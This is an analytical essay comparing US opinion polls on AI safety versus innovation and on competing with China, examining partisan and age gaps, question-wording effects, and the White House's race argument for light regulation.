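Opinion on the pace of AI may well have changed more. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share content with the pace hardly changed. The increase in worry seems to have come mainly from people who had been uncertain, as it did in Quinnipiac's question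 about daily life, though part of the difference may come from how the two pollsters handle uncertain respondents.

Other polls from 2023 are a poor baseline for opinion on the pace of AI because their results differ so widely. AI Impacts lists one by Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In an AI Policy Institute poll that year, 72% favored slowing down and 8% favored speeding up. Quinnipiac's 77% for slowing or stopping is 44 points above the Public First figure for slowing, but only 5 points above the AI Policy Institute's.

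### How far the parties differ

Most Republicans choose safety too, with between 64% and 79% doing so in the four polls in the table that have party results. Democrats were 6 to 12 points higher. Some of these gaps, taken alone, could be chance. The 7-point gap in *Trump and AI*, for example, has a margin of error of about ±8 points if each party made up a third of the sample. But Democrats chose safety more often in all four polls, so there is probably a modest real difference. There is no sign that it is growing, since the gap was 9 points in the 2025 Gallup survey.

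The AI Policy Institute understates partisan differences when it calls them "negligible". It says the widest gap in its June survey was 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines show a gap of 12 points on the drug-style review and 17 on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. On that last question, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. Majorities of both parties still chose the more cautious option each time.

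The parties disagree far more about the government's record. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats but only 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Answering that question can mean judging the Trump administration, and Republicans have an obvious reason to go easier on it. Even so, in *Trump and AI*, only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 77% approved of his work as president. Another 42% gave no view on his handling of AI, and 18% disapproved.

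Many Republicans also haven't noticed a conflict between their own priority and the president's. While 73% of them put safety first, only 42% thought Trump prioritized innovation, and 28% thought he prioritized safety. If more of them noticed the difference, some might turn against his policy and others might change their minds about safety. Party loyalty may already be affecting views of AI in general. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had nearly swapped, to 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at 46%.

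Age currently divides Americans more than party does. In the Fox News poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest first, compared with 66% of those under 30. That is a 22-point gap, while the parties differed by 6 points. Axios reports a similar spread, from 91% of baby boomers to 63% of millennials, although the figure rises to 74% for Generation Z. Younger adults may be moving towards older adults' views. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

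## Does the majority hold when the cost is falling behind China?

Large majorities of Americans still choose caution when a pollster mentions China as a reason to move fast. The majority shrinks when people have to accept that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious, and respondents to a Politico poll from September 2026 were split. Perhaps a fifth of the people who put safety first would change their answer if they had to risk losing to China, but this estimate is based on only two polls, one of them several years old.

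### China as a reason for speed

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025 what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. The pollsters offered two answers and rotated their order:

- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States": 80%.
- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations": 19%.

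Another 1% didn't know. The margin of error was ±3 points. The pollsters picked voters at random from a national voter file, and about three-quarters of those voters spoke to a live interviewer.

In May 2026 Fox News got the same result, 80% to 19%, when it set the public interest against innovation and left China out, so naming China made no visible difference to the total. But the December question was a weak test, because nobody told voters that careful development would let China get ahead. They could choose it and still expect the United States to keep its lead.

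*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution in every group. Republicans, conservatives, men and voters aged 65 and over were more inclined towards speed than Democrats, liberals, women and voters under 30. The article gives no percentages by party, but Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 41% of the sample. Even if everyone who didn't choose careful development came from that group, about 51% of the group would still have chosen it.

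The AI Policy Institute raised foreign competition in a similar way in June 2026. It told likely voters that some leaders wanted the government to help American AI companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared national security risks from models released without review. 69% preferred a focus on safety review, and 19% preferred helping companies develop AI quickly. Republicans chose review by 62% to 23% and Democrats by 74% to 18%.

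The same voters favoured a drug-style review by 68% to 20% when the institute's question didn't mention foreign competitors, so mentioning a rival hardly changed the result here either. But the institute's wording did more to favour safety. Its option for safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the dangers to check for, and neither option described what might happen if a foreign competitor won. An older poll that TIME reported in 2024 also found most voters sceptical of competing with China by racing ahead without domestic rules, with broad agreement between the parties.

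The AI Policy Institute's June survey also asked voters which goal they prioritised more in AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Only 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Innovation trailed strategic advantage by about as much as it trailed safety in the Quinnipiac poll. This result is less encouraging for safety advocates, because it suggests that Quinnipiac may have compared safety with a fairly unpopular alternative.

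### When caution might cost the lead

The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 and found that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Its article gives no percentages for this result, so the size of the majority is unclear.

Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters on 23–28 March 2025, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Supporters can outnumber opponents without being a majority, so Republican support may have been below half in 2026. If so, Republicans may have changed their minds over the year, or they may have reacted to the tradeoff, since losing the lead to China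 sounds worse than being less competitive.

Most voters in the 2025 survey chose stricter rules even though they also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

The AI Policy Institute tested one policy, working with other countries on shared safety standards, with an objection that named China. It told voters that opponents feared slower progress at home "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55% to 26% overall and 49% to 33% among Republicans. In the same survey, a formal safety review had more support, at 65% to 19% overall and 66% to 18% among Republicans, when paired with objections about red tape and slower innovation.

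Support was 10 points lower for the shared standards, and 17 points lower among Republicans. China can't be the whole reason, because the proposal also involves cooperating with foreign governments, which many Republicans dislike anyway. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries.

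The most direct evidence on how many people change their minds comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. In a survey from 2024 or earlier, it asked the same people for their preference twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

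Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, a loss of about a quarter, but limits still led by 17 points. The drop probably overstates how much a single mention of China would matter, because respondents who hear a question repeated straight after a warning can guess that the warning is supposed to change their answer. The survey also predates the Hugging Face breach and the September debate by at least two years, and people may hold firmer views now.

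Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei's essay came out. The margin of error was ±2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they are the 63% who, in Politico's words, saw a real possibility of it.

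Despite their concern, Americans were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk, according to Politico, as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China. Goddard gives no percentages for the question about slowing down, but "split" suggests that neither side was far ahead.

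Public First also asked about a pause, in a question that, as reported in the press, didn't mention China. The Express Tribune reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) breaks this down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Kamala Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump's voters preferred it by only 44% to 40%, a gap small enough to be chance. Because Trump's voters were almost evenly divided even without China in the question, the prospect of falling behind didn't have to change many minds for more of them to favor speed.

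| Poll | What respondents heard about competition | Caution | Speed or the lead | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier, first answer | Nothing | 66% | 19% | 66% for limits |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China could lead the world in AI | 50% | 33% | not given |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Rules may make US companies less competitive | majority | minority | majority for rules |
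| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed would keep the US ahead of China | 80% | 19% | majority for caution |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Rules may give China the lead | majority | minority | more for rules than against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, safety review | Some leaders want to stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 62% to 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, shared standards | China may carry on without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 49% to 33% |
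| Politico, September 2026, pause | Nothing, as reported | 48% | 31% | 44% to 40% |
| Politico, September 2026, slowdown | The US may fall behind | split | split | leaned towards the lead |

### How much people care about leading

Asking people how important leadership in AI is shows how many care enough that they might give something up for it. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

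Other pollsters report much higher figures, mostly because they count milder answers. The research institute RAND surveyed 2,000 people, and 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND's report on the survey, describes the public's answer as "a resounding yes", but only 37% gave a 10. Pew's figure would be 77% if it included "somewhat important" answers.

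TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry group, also reaches a majority only by adding together different levels of concern. Of the 1,978 registered voters surveyed in November, 69% were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, including 36% who were only somewhat concerned.

The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September allows a fairer comparison, because it asked the same adults to rate several goals on the same scale. Human control of AI came far ahead of competing with China (about eight in ten against just under half). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control. The parties differed on competition with other countries, which Republicans cared more about, according to Fortune. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah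 science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for that story, rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

In a Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, called US leadership extremely or very important. That 20-point gap compares with gaps of only 6 to 12 points on trade-off questions that don't mention China. Mentioning China introduces a goal that Republicans value more, so it should widen the gap on trade-off questions, as it seems to have done in Politico's poll.

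The age differences are even larger. Only 26% of adults under 30 gave US leadership that much importance, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. This may explain why the age pattern differed between the two Fox News polls. Older voters were much more likely than young ones to choose the cautious answer in May 2026, when the question didn't mention China, but young voters were the more cautious group in December 2025, when it did. The totals may have matched at 80% because mentioning China moved older voters towards speed, while younger voters were more cautious than they were on the innovation question. The two questions differed in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, the matching totals don't show that nobody cares about China.

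People also disagree about whether the United States is ahead of China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. TechNet got nearly the opposite result seven months earlier, with 48% naming the United States as the leader and 25% naming China. TechNet polled registered voters, offered a list of countries and didn't include "about equal", which may explain part of the difference. Because so many people are unsure, the way a pollster asks could matter a good deal.

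These beliefs affect what a trade-off question measures, whether or not they are correct. People who think China already leads give up nothing by accepting that the United States might lose its lead, though some may want the country to hurry and catch up. Americans are also divided on whether AI makes the country more competitive. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 38% of voters thought AI helped US competitiveness with other countries, 32% thought it hurt and 29% saw no difference.

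RAND's results suggest that concern about China has little to do with AI itself. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND's researchers concluded that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China as a competitor. If that is right, a poll question that names China also measures how people feel about China.

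### Why Politico found a split

The mix of respondents in Politico's poll is probably not the main reason for the split. Politico polled adults, while Fox News and Change Research polled registered voters. Unregistered adults tend to be young, and young adults care less about American leadership in AI, so including them should have raised the share willing to fall behind. But Gallup and Quinnipiac also polled adults, and about 80% chose safety in both polls. Polling online doesn't explain the split either, since the AI Policy Institute's 69% came from online volunteers.

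The choice of polling firm might explain some of the difference. In 2023, Public First also found less than half as much support for slowing AI development as the AI Policy Institute did. Public First's respondents or question wording may produce less cautious answers. That could account for several points, though two old polls with different wording are weak evidence.

Timing can't explain why Politico's result looks so different from others that month. The survey in *Trump and AI*, in which 76% of respondents put safety first, began on 15 September, the last day of Politico's interviews, so public opinion had too little time to change that much.

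Timing could explain part of the difference from Fox News and Change Research, which both polled months before Amodei's essay. By mid-September a slowdown was a real proposal, and the president opposed it because of China. Some Trump voters probably followed him, but his influence on this subject has limits. Two weeks later, according to Labow, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and only 31% of all adults approved of how Trump was handling it. No pollster asked the same question about China before and after the essay, so the size of any shift is unknown.

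Differences in wording are the most likely explanation. Fox News's question let voters choose caution without giving anything up. Change Research's question mentioned a loss, but in exchange for stricter rules, which were more popular than slower development in Quinnipiac's poll. To choose caution, Politico's respondents had to accept both a slowdown and the risk of falling behind.

The Change Research and Politico results may not differ by much. If, for example, Change Research's majority was 53% and Politico's respondents split 47% to 45%, the two results would sound quite different in a headline, but a small difference in wording or sample would be enough to produce them.

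Politico's question about a pause helps separate the effect of China from the other differences between the two polls. Among people who chose a side, 85% chose safety in Quinnipiac's poll and 61% preferred a pause in Politico's (48 ÷ 79). If "split" means roughly 50%, the share choosing caution fell another 11 points when Politico raised the possibility of the United States falling behind China. On these figures, 24 of the 35 points between Quinnipiac's result and Politico's split already appeared on the pause question, which didn't mention China.

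This calculation may understate the effect of China. A pause is more drastic than a slowdown, so the slowdown question should have attracted more support than the pause question. If 70% would have supported a slowdown without any mention of falling behind, the drop to an even split would be 20 points rather than 11.

### How much of the majority depends on a vague cost

Two surveys give a rough idea of how many people would stop putting safety first if it meant losing to China. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, support for limits fell by 24% of its original level. In Politico's poll, the drop from 61% to about 50% is a relative decline of 18%. If Quinnipiac's 81% shrank in the same proportions, between 61% and 66% would still put safety first.

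That would be a loss of 15 to 20 points, which is plausible given the answers to Quinnipiac's other questions. Between 50% and 69% of its sample put safety first but also called staying ahead of China important. A loss that size would require between a fifth and two-fifths of these people to choose staying ahead of China over safety when forced to decide.

Other readings of the evidence give very different figures. The Fox News and AI Policy Institute results imply almost no loss, but neither pollster told people that choosing safety would mean losing the lead. If China explained the whole difference between Quinnipiac's 85% and Politico's split, safety would lose about two-fifths of its supporters and keep just under half the public. That seems too pessimistic, because Politico's respondents were less cautious even when the question didn't mention China.

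Some of the 81% support very likely depends on the question leaving the trade-off vague. In one survey, support fell when the same people considered China and answered again, and it was also lower in Politico's poll when the United States might fall behind. The figure of about a fifth is much less certain, because one of the two surveys behind it is old and probably exaggerates the effect, and the other requires a guess about what "split" means. Pollsters could get a better answer by asking half of a sample Quinnipiac's question and the other half the same question with "even if China takes the lead" added. Even then, "takes the lead" could mean anything from a few months' delay to lasting Chinese dominance, and people might accept the first but not the second.

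Most adults would probably still choose safety if it meant falling behind China, since Change Research found a majority for safety in April 2026 when its question stated that cost. A majority among Republicans is less certain. They chose safety over innovation by wide margins, but Change Research reported only that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, and Trump's voters leaned towards keeping the lead in Politico's poll.

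## How much depends on the wording of the question?

Changing the wording can easily move a poll result by ten points, and sometimes by far more. Quinnipiac's question is vague about what Americans would give up by choosing safety, and that vagueness probably matters most. The order of the questions and the use of live interviewers probably matter less, because an online poll from the same month got almost the same result.

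### A word that few people oppose

Some words make an option popular almost regardless of what it involves. In the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running American academic survey, asked one randomly chosen group whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and another whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". About a quarter of the first group said "too little", compared with more than 60% of the second, although the two phrases describe much the same spending.

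"Safety" probably has a similar advantage over "regulation". Hardly anyone opposes safety, and Quinnipiac's trade-off question, as the press reports it, did not ask people to accept any particular rule. Questions that mention rules tend to get smaller majorities. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict government rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules. But Quinnipiac's alternative, staying at the forefront of innovation, also sounds attractive, so the question wasn't completely one-sided.

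People can also mean different things by safety. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Someone with that view could choose "safety" in Quinnipiac's poll with national defence in mind.

Naming the people in charge of a policy can change the answers too. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports how 1,007 likely voters answered six questions on testing, reviews and standards in June. Support for the more cautious option ranged from 59% to 69% overall, from 61% to 66% among Republicans, and from 56% to 76% among Democrats. Democratic support was lowest for safety testing that the federal government, under Trump, was already carrying out with AI companies, and highest for a review like the one for new drugs. Since 94% of Democrats in the survey disapproved of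 Trump, some may have been reacting to his administration rather than to the testing. This is only a likely explanation, because the six policies differ in other ways. Quinnipiac's question apparently named no government, which made it easier for both parties to agree.

### A cost without a price

In January 2003 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% were in favour. Mentioning a serious consequence lowered support for the same policy by 25 points.

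Quinnipiac's trade-off question is closer to the version without casualties, because people could choose safety without accepting any definite loss.

Two polls taken a week apart in June 2026 give a rough idea of how much mentioning a drawback affects support for reviewing AI systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 89% support for independent review before release when the question mentioned no drawback. Support was 65% when the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal safety review and mentioned red tape and slower innovation.

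Among people who took a side, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 12 (89% in Verasight's poll and 77% in the institute's). The remaining gap may partly reflect other differences between the polls, since Verasight polled adults and specified that the reviewers would be independent.

A question can also exaggerate the downsides of safety rules. If a pollster describes lost jobs or a Chinese lead in detail but not what the rules would prevent, the poll will understate support for them.

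### People without a firm opinion

People often answer questions they have never thought about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. People who haven't considered the trade-off between AI safety and innovation may likewise choose safety because it sounds less dangerous.

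Opinions on AI are firmer than that, but they are not fixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the answers of 1,241 people surveyed in February and March and again in June and July. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. (A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 that the first answers were no help in predicting the second.) Views on competition with China may be the least settled. In the spring survey, 30% weren't sure how AI would affect US competition with China, the highest share for any of the 13 subjects the centre asked about.

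Most people who use AI heavily also favor caution, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main source of the demand for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. The margin of error on that gap is about ±9 points, so it could be due to chance, although the spring survey had a gap in the same direction. Inexperience may add a few points to support for caution.

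Americans' answers about regulation also depend on the subject. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 2025 survey that asked 2,257 likely voters which of two outcomes of regulation worried them more. They split 68% to 21% on AI, but 45% to 44% on business in general. The 68% were presumably those who feared too little regulation, since 70% of the same sample didn't trust AI companies to put enough weight on safety. Both questions had the same format, so the format alone can't explain the majority on AI.

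### Earlier questions and live interviewers

An earlier question can bring to mind a worry that affects later answers. In December 2008, the Pew Research Center found that 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among people who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, the figure was 88%.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's release begins with the question on human survival, followed by harm in daily life, dangerous agents and distrust of AI executives. If interviewers followed that order and then asked about safety and innovation, respondents had already spent several minutes on the dangers of AI, which could have raised the 81%. But press releases often start with the most newsworthy result, so the interview may have followed a different order. If the question about staying ahead of China came first, it could have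 lowered the figure.

Interviewers can also influence answers. In 2014 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same 60 questions either by telephone or on the web. The results differed by 5.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 18. People interviewed by telephone tended to give answers that sounded kinder or more respectable. An effect of average size would reduce Quinnipiac's 81% to about 76%.

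The online survey in *Trump and AI* helps check whether frightening questions and live interviewers raised Quinnipiac's result. It used no interviewers, and the questions listed before the choice between safety and innovation were about Trump's performance rather than the dangers of AI. Among people who chose a side, 86% chose safety, compared with 85% in Quinnipiac's poll. If these effects had together added ten points to Quinnipiac's result, the online figure should have been clearly lower. The two polls used different wording and sampled different populations, so an effect of a few points is still possible.

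### Experiments on AI policy

Pollsters can best measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Such experiments are fairly rare on AI policy. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which presents the long-running AIMS survey, says that its researchers did not systematically vary the framing of questions because doing so would have made the survey too long.

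One early experiment did involve China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by a research group then at Oxford, describes how Americans responded to arguments about an AI arms race. All respondents first read that analysts believed such a race was beginning. The researchers then assigned them at random, with equal probability, to read nothing more or to read one of three short news articles:

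- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The article about staying ahead of China made little difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The article quoting Hawking described the same danger but had no clear effect.

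This is only weak evidence that the race argument has little power over public opinion, because even the people who read no article had just read about a race with China. The researchers therefore measured the effect of an extra argument rather than the effect of mentioning China at all. The two policies also concerned weapons and diplomacy rather than safety rules for companies. GovAI found that people rarely treated the policies as alternatives, as the correlation between support for one and the other was only −0.05. This is consistent with later polls, in which many people wanted both safety and a lead over China.

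Mentioning a rival country can even make people more cautious. In a pilot experiment with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu (*International Competition and Technological Preferences*) randomly varied where a new technology came from and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. Support for an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if it came from a competitor, compared with an overall average of about 3. The sample was small, and the question was about adopting foreign technology. But pollsters can also present China as a reason for domestic rules. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) described cybersecurity requirements as protection against adversaries like China, voters sided with supporters of the requirements by 64% to 15%, with almost no difference between the parties.

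Experiments on jobs have mostly presented job losses as a danger of AI, not as a drawback of regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that accounts of AI's economic effects could shift policy preferences.

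*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing the trade-off. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States. Such an experiment shows people hypothetical policies with randomly varied features and estimates how much each feature affects support. On average, respondents favoured safety over innovation. Because people judge several features at once, it is harder for them to give the socially acceptable answer.

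None of these experiments randomly assigned some respondents to a question about safety rules that mentioned a delay or the loss of America's lead. The best available evidence on how mentioning them affects answers therefore comes from comparing polls that also differ in other ways.

### The trade-off polls compared

The table runs from questions that state no drawback of caution to questions in which a rival might gain from it.

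| Pollster | Date | Population | Cost of caution named in the question | For safety or caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Likely voters | None | 76% | 12% |
| Narrative Strategies | June 2026 | Registered voters | None; speed would help the US lead the world | 68% | 25% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Registered voters | None; the other option promotes innovation | 80% | 19% |
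| Rutgers University | August 2026 | Adults | None; the other option promotes innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults | Perhaps not staying at the forefront | 81% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute, safety review | June 2026 | Likely voters | None; some leaders want to stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | None; speed would keep a lead over China | 80% | 19% |
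| Ipsos | 2023 | Adults | Slower development | 75% | 21% |
| Gallup | 2025 | Adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, independent standards | September 2026 | Adults | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Demand Progress | September 2025 | Adults | Slower progress | 54% | 23% |
| Change Research | March 2025 | Registered voters | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Harris for Axios | May 2025 | Adults | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
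| AI Policy Institute, drug-style review | June 2026 | Likely voters | Red tape and slower American innovation | 68% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, shared standards | June 2026 | Likely voters | Slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | 2024 or earlier | Voters | China could become the world leader | 50% | 33% |
| Change Research | 2026 | Registered voters | Potentially losing the lead to China | majority | minority |
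| Politico | September 2026 | Adults | A slowdown and potentially falling behind | split | split |

Mentioning slower progress seems to reduce support for safety only slightly. The median is 76% for the seven questions that state no definite drawback and 75% for the next seven, which mention slower progress or delay. Support is lower for the questions in the last four rows, where a rival might gain.

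Among the questions that mention slower progress, results ranged from 54% for Demand Progress' question about government oversight to 86% for Quinnipiac's question about independent standards. Other parts of the wording must therefore matter a good deal.

### Can wording explain the whole majority?

Pollsters with quite different interests have found majorities for caution, which weakens the objection that they keep finding support for safety because they keep asking easy questions. Besides the sponsors in the table, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in Republican states. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most supported robust rules and penalties for AI companies that cause harm. Jones (2026) describes a similar result from a coalition of musicians, actors and writers in *AI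 guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. These groups have their own reasons to want regulation, but they don't share a single agenda.

General hostility to AI doesn't explain the majorities either. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about AI in March, and 57% said it was moving too fast while 2% said too slowly. Yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic, so some of the people who thought AI was moving too fast were not pessimistic about it.

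Agreement between polls is less reassuring if they share a weakness, and almost all of these leave the length of a delay open. Small changes in wording can also matter when the policy is fairly specific. In 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a six-month pause in some AI development, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51% when its question said that "some" technology leaders, rather than "more than 1,000", had signed a letter for the pause. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one. Wording affects the size of the majority, but there is little sign that it creates the preference for caution.

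### A better question

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks about specific proposals instead of safety in general. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 adults online in July and August 2025. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test if they help decide matters such as medical care, hiring or welfare. The program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is "wary of government regulation" but more wary of AI without limits.

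A question on frontier AI could name the rules in the same way and also state a delay and a risk:

> Congress is considering a law on the most powerful AI models. Before a company could release one, independent experts would have to test whether it could help people make biological weapons or escape its developers' control. The government could block a model that failed. Suppose the law halved the risk of a major AI disaster in the next ten years, from 2% to 1%. Suppose it also delayed new American models by [one month / one year] [and gave China a one in three chance of taking the lead in AI]. Would you support or oppose this law, or are you not sure?

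The numbers are hypothetical and are included only so that everyone weighs the same benefits and drawbacks. A computer would randomly select the length of the delay for each respondent and separately select whether to include the words about China, making four versions in all. Interviewers should ask this question before any others about the dangers of AI.

Quinnipiac's sample of 1,202 would be large enough. About 600 people would hear each delay, and about 600 would hear the words about China. With a design effect of 1.5, the poll would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference between the halves.

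If fewer than half supported the law even with a one-month delay and no mention of China, the 81% would mostly reflect the appeal of the word "safety". High support for a one-month delay and much lower support for a year would mean that people want testing but not a long slowdown. Comparing answers with and without the mention of China would show how many supporters the law loses when the race argument includes a specific risk. If most people supported the law even with a year's delay and a one in three chance of a Chinese lead, politicians could no longer dismiss the majority for safety as the product of a vague question.

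## Why do the White House and much of the industry want light rules?

The White House and many AI companies argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI, and that a Chinese lead would endanger Americans more than the rules would protect them. President Trump has used this argument against both new federal rules and state AI laws. Most people who make the argument accept that AI needs some safety measures, but they want companies to adopt them voluntarily.

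### The race argument step by step

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain economic and military power. Three of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's strategy of July 2025. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".
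2. The American lead is small. OpenAI said in March 2025 that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing", according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised the industry that January. At a conference in Washington in June 2025, Sacks put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones.
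3. Binding rules slow American companies. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump wrote that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made a historical case at a hearing in May 2025. He credited light rules for the early internet with helping the American economy to outgrow Europe's.
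4. China will not slow down in return. In its submission to the White House, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States. Trump made a similar point about copyright in July 2025, when he argued that American developers couldn't pay for every article their models learn from because China wasn't doing so.
5. Therefore, binding rules make the United States less safe. Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) statement, on the ground that American dominance protects national security.

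The argument is stronger if AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, as Amodei believes. A country with a slight lead could then use its best models to extend it, and a rival that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Amodei, however, concludes from the same belief that developers should slow down.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a rule can slow a country down and make it safer overall. Suppose a testing law lowered the chance of a major AI disaster by one percentage point but raised the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by five points. The law would make the country less safe only if a Chinese lead were more than a fifth as bad as the disaster. People who expect a Chinese lead to mean domination by an authoritarian state may well think it would be that bad, but those who expect the disaster to be human extinction probably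 won't.

Trump has at times described the lead as large. On 29 September, he said "We're leading by a lot" as a reason not to "stifle" AI. But a large lead would weaken the case against safety rules, since the country could lose a few months and still be ahead.

Some people who worry about China also want the government to set standards. TechTarget reported that Hodan Omaar, a think-tank analyst, argued for keeping the government's AI Safety Institute and focusing it on basic standards.

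### Reasons other than China

Trump also wants the economic growth he expects from AI. Spending on data centres has boosted the economy and the stock market, so a slowdown could hurt both well before anyone knew whether it had affected the race.

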